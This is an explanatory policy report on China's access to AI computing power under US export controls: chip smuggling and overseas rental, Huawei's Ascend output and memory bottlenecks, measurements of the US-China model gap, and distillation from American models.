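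There is no reliable public figure for how much foreign computing power Chinese companies rent, because rental contracts are private and a data centre can serve several customers with the same chips. The Malaysian cluster would be more than a hundred times the threshold in the US rental rule of November 2026, so its operator would need a licence to provide ByteDance with that much computing power. If many such licence applications fail, Chinese developers could lose a large source of training compute when the grace period for existing data centres ends in February.

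### Smuggling and foreign subsidiaries

Until June 2026, some Chinese companies may have bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that US officials were worried about this. The Bureau of Industry and Security has since confirmed that such sales need a licence.

Smugglers buy chips under a false description or for a false customer and then send them to China. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said a network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. A Houston company in the case, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty that October. Court cases give a minimum for the amount smuggled, because they include only the shipments that investigators discover and can prove.

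Estimates of the total vary widely. Blablová and Rahman wrote in 2025 that tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia GPUs had probably reached China through smuggling. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a far higher figure, reporting that chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China despite the restrictions. An Nvidia GB200 rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs and draws about 145 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 of these GPUs. The number would be higher if many of the chips were older models, which use less power.

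The theoretical 16-bit speed of 750,000 GB200s is about 1,700 exaFLOPS, more than three quarters of the AI computing capacity that the Chinese government reported for the whole country in June 2026. This is a reason to treat the estimate cautiously, although the official total may leave out smuggled chips.

The models' weights cannot confirm the figure of 750,000. Even if the five training runs in DePue's estimates all took place at once, they would need fewer than 10,000 Blackwells, and 10,000 is little more than 1% of 750,000. The runs show that Chinese developers had access to Blackwells, but the developers could have rented them.

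| Source of foreign computing | Best available estimate | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older legal purchases | About a million GPUs in 2024, mostly H20s and H800s | Legal to use |
| Licensed H200-family sales | $2.4 billion in one quarter, perhaps 80,000 chips | Case-by-case licences; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Rental abroad | 36,000 Blackwells for ByteDance in Malaysia; total unknown | Data centres need a licence above a threshold; existing ones have until mid-February 2027 |
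| Smuggling and diversion | From tens of thousands of GPUs (2025) to more than 1.5 gigawatts (2026) | Illegal without a licence |

### Why Chinese companies may buy fewer chips than they need

The Chinese government also discourages companies from buying Nvidia chips. In August 2025 it demanded that technology companies justify their orders of H20 chips, to encourage them to buy from Huawei and Cambricon instead, according to *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese policy blocks imports of Blackwell chips while the country tries to build its own chip industry.

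Low sales therefore don't necessarily mean that a company needs fewer chips. Suppose a company wants 10,000 H200s but orders only 2,000 because it doesn't expect officials to accept a justification for more. Nvidia's sales to it are then 80% lower than they would otherwise be. The company may rent the rest abroad, buy Huawei's chips at a higher cost per unit of work, or train a smaller model.

Developers' behaviour suggests that they still want Nvidia's chips. If the US government's account is right, Moonshot got around both countries' restrictions to obtain Blackwells. Liang told investors that turning DeepSeek's money into Nvidia cards was better than leaving it in the bank, according to 凤凰网科技. But the reason he gave for buying Huawei's 950s was to help Huawei build up the software and tools around its chips.

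Costs help explain this preference. Liang expected Huawei's chips to last at most three years, because after that they would use too much electricity to be worth running. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, a $40,000 B300 that lasts five years costs $8,000 a year, and a $20,000 950DT that lasts three years costs about $6,700. If four 950DTs replace one B300 for inference, they cost more than three times as much a year. If training takes eight to ten 950DTs to match one B300, they cost about seven to eight times as much, not counting electricity. A Chinese company may have to pay far more than $40,000 for a restricted chip, which would narrow the difference.

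Beijing's guidance may eventually reduce Chinese developers' need for foreign chips as well as their purchases. Each company that moves to Ascend helps Huawei improve its software, and Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to switch, partly because of pressure from inside and outside China. Sales figures alone cannot show how far the need has fallen. It would be better evidence if Chinese developers still chose to train on domestic chips when both governments allowed them to buy foreign ones.

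## Can China make enough training chips of its own?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Together they will have less than 4% of the computing power of the chips Nvidia makes this year. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, and Huawei cannot make enough of them to compensate, mainly because China produces too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

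### How companies make an accelerator

An accelerator contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of a die on a silicon wafer and cuts them apart. A memory company makes HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, ordinary computer memory, and running wires vertically through them. A packaging company then mounts the logic dies and memory on an interposer, a base with thousands of fine wires. Every accelerator needs all of these parts, so the scarcest one limits how many Huawei can finish.

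### SMIC can probably make enough logic dies

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's chips. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits using light. With older machines, it has to print the finest patterns in several passes, which takes longer and adds errors. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process the Taiwanese company TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

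SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. Blablová and Rahman reported in 2025 that fewer than half of its dies worked at this level of technology, compared with 90% at TSMC. This share is called the yield. It falls quickly as dies get larger, because a single defect can ruin a whole die:

yield ≈ e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect density, the formula gives a yield of 18% for the 665 mm² dies in the Ascend 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the Ascend 950. A standard wafer fits about 80 of the larger dies or 140 of the smaller ones, so it would provide about 14 or 50 good dies. Both chips use two dies, so that is enough for seven Ascend 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. Huawei probably made the dies smaller to get more chips from each wafer.

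At 50 good dies a wafer, a million 950s would take 40,000 wafers, or about 3,300 a month over a year. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to have advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A million 950s would therefore need only about 6% of the 2026 capacity, before packaging losses. Huawei is also building three fabs of its own. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, relays a *Financial Times* report that the three fabs together would surpass SMIC's output on comparable lines.

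But SMIC is slow. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If that is still true, work has already begun on most of the Ascends that Huawei will finish in the first half of 2027.

### Memory is the bottleneck

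CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has plenty of capacity for ordinary memory. Patel and colleagues expected it to reach 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. But it was using only about 5,000 of those for HBM, according to SemiAnalysis figures used by Epoch AI. In the same figures, that number rises to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. To convert a production line to HBM, CXMT needs extra equipment to make the vertical connections and stack the dies. It also has eager customers for ordinary memory, including ByteDance, which Cunningham reports signed a $7 billion supply agreement.

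CXMT's low yields are a further problem. In October 2026, it planned to start making HBM3E, a recent generation, within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites Reuters for these figures and puts the yield of the Korean company SK Hynix at about 70%. SK Hynix would get 2.3 to 3.5 times as many good dies from the same number produced. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) connects CXMT's decision to a memory shortage in China and restrictions on importing critical equipment.

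According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November. Huawei is shipping what it calls its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer.

Slower memory lets Huawei make more 950PRs for inference, but its training chip, the 950DT, still needs HBM.

### China is stronger in packaging

Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. The work gets harder as packages grow, and a failure wastes good logic dies and scarce memory. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of Huawei's packages succeeded in 2024 and 2025.

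Huawei will rely more on packaging in the next few years. It plans to quadruple each chip's performance by 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

After that, Huawei wants to stack logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, and the first Ascend to use the method is due in 2030. A stack works only if every die in it does, so large dies are especially risky. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, only about 1% of stacks of two 800 mm² dies would work.

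### How many Ascends is Huawei making?

Chips differ so much in speed that analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same theoretical speed. For the 950, Epoch AI divides its 8-bit speed by the H100's:

1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51

For the 910C, Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds instead, which give 752 ÷ 989 ≈ 0.76. Its estimate for 2026 then converts as follows:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
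|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, and it estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. This comparison is based on theoretical speeds, so it leaves out the further advantage Nvidia has from its software and in large training runs.

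The 2026 estimate for the 950DT may be too high, given Downing's report and Huawei's statement in September that it was still testing its 950DT superpods. If all 320,000 of these chips arrive in 2027 instead, Huawei's output in 2026 will be about 1.2 million chips, equivalent to about 700,000 H100s.

Other sources give different totals. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 is close but isn't independent confirmation, because much of its memory data comes from SemiAnalysis. Bloomberg's sources gave a lower figure for 910C output in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). They said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends.

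*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, assumes that Huawei makes two million Ascend chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. CFR deliberately chose high numbers to test whether Huawei could catch up.

| Year | Source | Ascend output | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 chips | 550,000 | 5% |
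| 2025 | Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | About 300,000 910Cs | 230,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | 880,000 | 4% |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | Up to 1.6 million dies | Up to 610,000 | Up to 3% |
| 2026 | CFR, high assumption | 2 million chips | 1 million | 4% |
| 2027 | CFR, high assumption | 4 million chips | 2 to 4 million | 2% |

The 2025 shares assume that each of the 4.5 million chips Nvidia sold was worth 2.5 H100s, like a B300. The last row gives a range because Huawei plans to launch 960 chips during 2027 that should be about twice as fast as the 950. The 960DT is due in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). CFR calculated the 2% itself. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028 and fewer before then, which would put the 2027 share at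 2% to 4% or more.

Two statements from Huawei provide a rough check on these estimates. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that it had delivered more than a thousand 384-chip superpods, which contain at least 384,000 910Cs. This is compatible with both Bloomberg's and SemiAnalysis's figures. Huawei also expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Spread over Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million chips, this would be only $8,000 each, half the price of the older 910B. But the forecast is based on orders for the 950PR, and spread over 750,000 of those, it would be $16,000 each. Either the revenue figure leaves out many chips or Epoch AI's total is too high.

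### Output after the foreign memory runs out

Huawei's output may not grow much in 2027, because Epoch AI expects it to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei would make about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and around a million in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. If that output grew by the same factor each year, it would be about 350,000 in 2027. Another 750,000 chips like the 950PR would bring the total to about 730,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. This projection is rough, and faster chips, smuggled memory or better yields could raise it.

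Patel and colleagues made a similar forecast a year earlier. They expected CXMT to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and predicted that Huawei's production would fall without smuggling. It apparently rose instead, partly because Huawei switched to slower memory for the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models.

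More memory will help Huawei, but its slower chips will then limit how much computing power it can produce. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China's memory makers can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a total of about 200 times as much computing. By 2028 Nvidia should have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its total would still be about 100 times Huawei's. In a very optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, still less than Nvidia makes now.

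### Ascend's market share and the chip shortage

Xu told reporters at Huawei's annual conference in September 2026 that Ascend "should" have overtaken Nvidia in China, judging by the data Huawei could count. Huxiu published the exchange. When asked how Huawei would get more developers to train on its chips, Xu said supply might matter more than promotion, because Huawei was selling everything it could make.

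Xu's claim about market share is plausible for legal sales. Huawei's revenue forecast implies about $3 billion a quarter, compared with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in the quarter ending in October. Huawei's lead was larger in computing power. Its quarterly output was equivalent to around 220,000 H100s, while Nvidia's sales were equivalent to perhaps 80,000.

Xu acknowledged that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Sales figures exclude smuggled and rented chips. The highest estimate of smuggling would equal about 1.7 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were Blackwells. That would be almost twice Epoch AI's estimate of Ascend output for 2026, though the smuggled chips may have arrived over several years.

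A company can also gain market share without meeting demand. Suppose Chinese developers want 100 units of computing and buy 60 from Nvidia and 10 from Huawei, which gives Huawei 14% of the market. If export controls then cut Nvidia's sales to 5 and Huawei doubles its own to 20, Huawei's share rises to 80%, but developers get 25 units instead of 70.

Something similar has happened in China, at least in legal sales. Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Blablová and Rahman, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put its share at 50% in May 2025. Tom's Hardware later quoted Huang: "In China, we have now dropped to zero." The H200 sales then partly reversed the decline. Huawei gained customers partly because buyers had fewer alternatives. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) likewise attributes the shift to geopolitics and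 China's pursuit of self-reliance.

Xu expects global supply to match demand around 2029, and perhaps later in China. He said China's bottlenecks are basically the same as the rest of the world's, because no one had prepared for such rapid growth in AI. Epoch AI agrees that memory is scarce worldwide but blames much of Huawei's disadvantage on export controls.

### What a 200,000-card cluster would take

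At the same event, Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design company HiSilicon, explained why Huawei was designing systems with about 200,000 to 256,000 cards. He expected six or seven leading Chinese laboratories to try to train models with 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters within two years. He said a cluster of about 200,000 cards, the number DeepSeek's founder also gave, would suit those models and was a fairly conservative size for the power supply of a single data-centre campus.

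The share of Huawei's output that such a cluster would use depends on which chips can do the job. Using Epoch AI's estimates for 2026:

| Chips available | Number | Share needed for a 200,000-card cluster |
|---|---|---|
| All Ascends | 1.5 million | 13% |
| Ascends with HBM | 750,000 | 27% |
| 950DTs | 320,000 | 63% |
| 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 83% |

The 950PR makes up half of the total, but Huawei designed it for inference. A laboratory training on the 950DT would need almost two-thirds of a year's supply, and six would need almost four years' supply. Huawei also has to provide chips for inference, and other customers want them too. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per 950DT, DeepSeek's reported $2.56 billion order alone would buy 128,000 chips.

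Laboratories can build their clusters over several years, but the chips wear out or become too expensive to run. If the chips last three years, as DeepSeek's founder expects, six clusters would need 400,000 new ones a year. Huawei could perhaps make that many by 2028. If it makes a million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM that year, a cluster as powerful as 200,000 950DTs would take about 10% of its annual output.

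### Foreign parts in Ascend chips

Huawei relied heavily on foreign components for its 2025 chip production. According to Epoch AI, a teardown reportedly found that its 910C chip contained logic dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

US rules barred TSMC from making these dies for Huawei. The dies were officially for Sophgo, another Chinese company, but reverse engineering showed that they matched those in Huawei's 910B. Blablová and Rahman report that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, told the authorities and said it had followed the rules. In 2025 TSMC was still under investigation and faced a possible fine of more than $1 billion.

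Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies this way. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so the group's production estimates for 2024 and 2025 imply that the finished chips contained about two million dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million. It could therefore have made all its Ascend chips in those two years with TSMC's dies, although it also used some from SMIC.

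Chinese companies also obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of them, including seven million in December 2024, after the US announced its restrictions but before they took full effect. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues also describe a later smuggling method, in which distributors shipped HBM to China attached to chips that did not work.

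Huawei has since replaced some of these parts:

| Part | Ascend 910C in 2025 | Ascend 950 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Many from TSMC | Probably mostly from SMIC |
| Memory | Samsung and SK Hynix | 950PR: probably Chinese; 950DT: Chinese or smuggled |

About 990,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, or two-thirds, have Chinese memory. The other third accounts for 42% of the computing power because most of those chips are 910Cs. These shares rely on Epoch AI's guesses about where the memory came from. A teardown of the 950DT would be better evidence, especially since Huawei does not name its supplier.

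Other parts of Huawei's systems may also be foreign-made. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC made Huawei's data-centre processor and the switches that link the chips in its CloudMatrix superpod.

### From imported chips to imported tools

Even an Ascend with only Chinese parts depends on foreign machines. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all of the world's advanced lithography equipment. Its older NXT:1980 machines can print dies like the Ascend's, and in 2025 ASML could still sell them to some SMIC factories. CXMT could buy Japanese equipment to make the vertical connections in HBM. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research and Japan's Tokyo Electron had also taught CXMT parts of the process.

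A shortage of chipmaking tools takes longer to affect production than a shortage of chips or memory. A developer that cannot import Nvidia chips has fewer chips for its next cluster. Huawei's stockpile of imported HBM lasted about two years. A lithography machine can keep printing wafers for years if the factory can still get spare parts and repairs, so stopping sales of new machines mainly prevents the factory from expanding or improving its process.

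Chinese companies have used delays in equipment restrictions to buy tools in advance. Patel and colleagues explain that the United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its restrictions, and that the Japanese and Dutch governments may take six months to introduce similar ones, or may never introduce them. CXMT stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, after buying almost none in 2022.

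China is also developing its own tools. SiCarrier, a company connected to Huawei, copies foreign equipment. In March 2026, the toolmaker Naura introduced a machine for bonding stacked dies. Meanwhile, Chinese demand for foreign bonding equipment has grown. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading supplier, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Epoch AI does not expect advanced Chinese lithography machines until after 2030.

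### Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers

Cambricon, one of Huawei's main Chinese competitors, shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Cunningham. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that the company wants to make that many this year but, like Huawei, needs HBM and wafers from SMIC. Iluvatar CoreX had delivered about 52,000 accelerators by the middle of 2025, and Biren has disclosed more than 10,000 in use. Moore Threads, Enflame and Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, also make accelerators.

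More chipmakers do not necessarily mean more training chips. If HBM supply limits production, a stack that goes into a Cambricon chip is one that Huawei cannot use. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Huawei's competitors expand.

Combining different companies' chips in one training run is also hard. Suppose a developer has 10,000 fast chips and 10,000 that are half as fast. If it divides the work equally, the fast chips are idle half the time, and the cluster does no more than the fast chips could do alone. Giving the fast chips twice as much work would raise the total by half, but all the chips would still have to exchange results constantly, and Cunningham points out that different makers' chips use different software, communication systems and number formats.

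Hugging Face reports that Ant Group has trained its Ling model on a mixture of Nvidia, Huawei and Cambricon chips, so training a model on mixed chips is possible. But there is little public evidence of others doing the same, and traces in Ant's newer Ling-3.1-flash point to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham thinks it is more practical to run separate jobs on different chips. Experiments, fine-tuning and inference could use Cambricon's or Kunlunxin's accelerators, leaving a large group of identical Huawei Ascends for the main training run.

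## Do good Chinese models show that export controls have failed?

In July 2025 Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. xAI's Grok 4, released about two weeks earlier, scored 147. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used about a hundredth as much training compute as xAI. A year later Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). That result contributed to the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

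Many people conclude from results like these that restricting chips does not restrict AI. Chinese models are close to the best in the world, although their developers have far less computing power than American ones, and they narrowed the gap while the United States was tightening its controls. Graylin estimates in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three during that time. Business Today (2026) quotes a Stanford University report that says the gap "has effectively closed". The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that US private investment in AI was 23 times China's.

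But concluding that export controls have failed also requires assuming that Chinese developers caught up without foreign computing power and that they would have done no better with more of it.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI's index provides one of the longest records of the gap. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses it to compare open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro (CAISI, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well open models can carry out cyberattacks, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). The newsletter Interconnects revised its estimate of the gap when K3 came out. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng,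 gave investors several ranges for the gap, which 凤凰网科技 published.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and US models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Edwards and Emberson, early 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro and US models | About 8 months |
| AISI, in Clark, 2026 | Open and closed models on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
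| Interconnects, July 2026 | Chinese or open models and the best US ones | Perhaps 3 to 5 months |
| Liang, mid-2026 | China and the United States overall | 6 to 12 or 12 to 18 months |

The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. This table gives some of CAISI's results, as percentages of tasks solved:

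| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench | Programming | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4-Pro nearly matched the American models in mathematics and science but was far behind on the last three tests. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks secret, and few people have seen the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used. Developers can tune their models to well-known tests or accidentally train on text that contains the questions. A test on which every model scores 90% or more may also be too easy to reveal a gap.

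CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, but it committed itself to a set of tests before it saw the scores. It then combined them using a method from research on school exams, which gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4-Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. If V4-Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

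The formula assumes that a model has a single ability, which does not describe V4-Pro well. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally. The lag would have been shorter with more weight on mathematics and longer with more weight on cybersecurity.

### Turning scores into months

Developers release models at irregular intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, describes three ways to measure the lag. Suppose the best American model scores 140 in January, a new one scores 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 145 in October. The lag is three months if measured from the July model and nine months if measured from the January model. A straight line between the two American models passes 145 in April, which gives a lag of six months. scaling01 prefers to compare trend lines, as CAISI does.

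Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag also depends on the method. The average lag was four months, with a gap of eight points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so an eight-point gain would normally take about seven months. Both figures can be right if closed models improved unusually fast in early 2026, because an open model could then be eight points behind a closed model released only four months earlier.

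Comparing public models may also understate the American lead. In the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one contributor compared Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, from February, and put the gap at less than two months. A commenter pointed out in reply that Anthropic already had Claude Mythos internally in February, and estimated the true gap at about six months. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, but the commenter assumed that Moonshot had released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it.

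Percentages are even harder to interpret. In the front-end coding ranking, K3 scored 1,679 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder, so K3 led by 3%. Adding 1,000 points to every score would reduce that lead to less than 2% without changing how good either model is.

### Is the gap closing?

Several measures suggest that the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. AISI found a lag on cyber tasks of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). That drop mostly reflects one model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. After K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up in frontier AI (Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*).

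K3's results were uneven, though. On the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions, it scored about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, the best American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 in none.

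Other evidence suggests that the gap is stable or growing. Edwards and Emberson found a four-month lag for open models, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. According to Epoch AI, Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between the two countries may be widening.

The timing of releases makes the trend harder to see. A model that was three to five months behind in July will be seven to nine months behind in November, unless a Chinese developer releases something better. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October, and that month China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at a record low of around 3%. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months. Since 2023 the lag has risen and fallen within a range of months, with no clear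 sign that it is about to disappear.

### A short lag can hide a large gap in computing

AI improves so quickly that even a large disadvantage in chips can appear as a lag of only months. In an earlier example, computing power grew fivefold a year and methods improved threefold, which together multiplied the effective computing power of the leader's largest training run by 15 each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power was about ten months behind. One with a twentieth, which is Liang's estimate for DeepSeek, would be about 13 months behind.

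Under the same assumptions, the average Chinese lag of seven months corresponds to about a fivefold difference in computing:

15^(7/12) ≈ 4.9

Developers with a tenth or a twentieth of the leaders' computing power are therefore performing as if they had two to four times more than they actually have. That is impressive, but it does not mean that chips are unimportant, because these developers still lag the leaders by about as long as one would expect if they had made up for only part of a large computing shortage.

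The comparison between Qwen3 and Grok 4 understates how much compute matters, because xAI got unusually little from its training compute. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after the Qwen model. GPT-5 scored 150 with perhaps 14 times Qwen's training compute, though Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. At a rate of 14 points a year, the gap between GPT-5 and Qwen equals about four months of progress.

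### Distillation as a use of foreign computing

Better design and engineering may explain part of that two- to fourfold advantage. Distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain much of the rest.

In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) includes this and other cases from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents.

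The training itself takes little computation. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on them takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around 0.02% of the training compute for DeepSeek-V3. Developing a teacher that could solve the problems took far more computation.

When the teacher is American, its developer has already paid for that work and done it on chips that Chinese companies may not be allowed to buy. American data centres also generate the answers. A Chinese developer could therefore train entirely on Huawei's chips and still depend indirectly on Nvidia's. In a paper from February 2026, for example, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans. This smaller model is separate from LongCat-2.0, the large model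 that Meituan trained on Chinese chips.

### The US accusation and the Chinese defence

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to its scale and to the use of shared subscriptions and intermediaries known as "transfer stations" to get around American companies' restrictions.

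Some of the agencies' claims conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before any of those American models came out. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies describe. DeepSeek could have used these models only for later versions of V3 and R1.

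The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had little more than six weeks to collect and use the data. That was enough time to affect post-training, but Moonshot had probably done most of K3's pre-training before Fable 5 came out.

US officials had already raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. According to a US official, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to develop competing systems.

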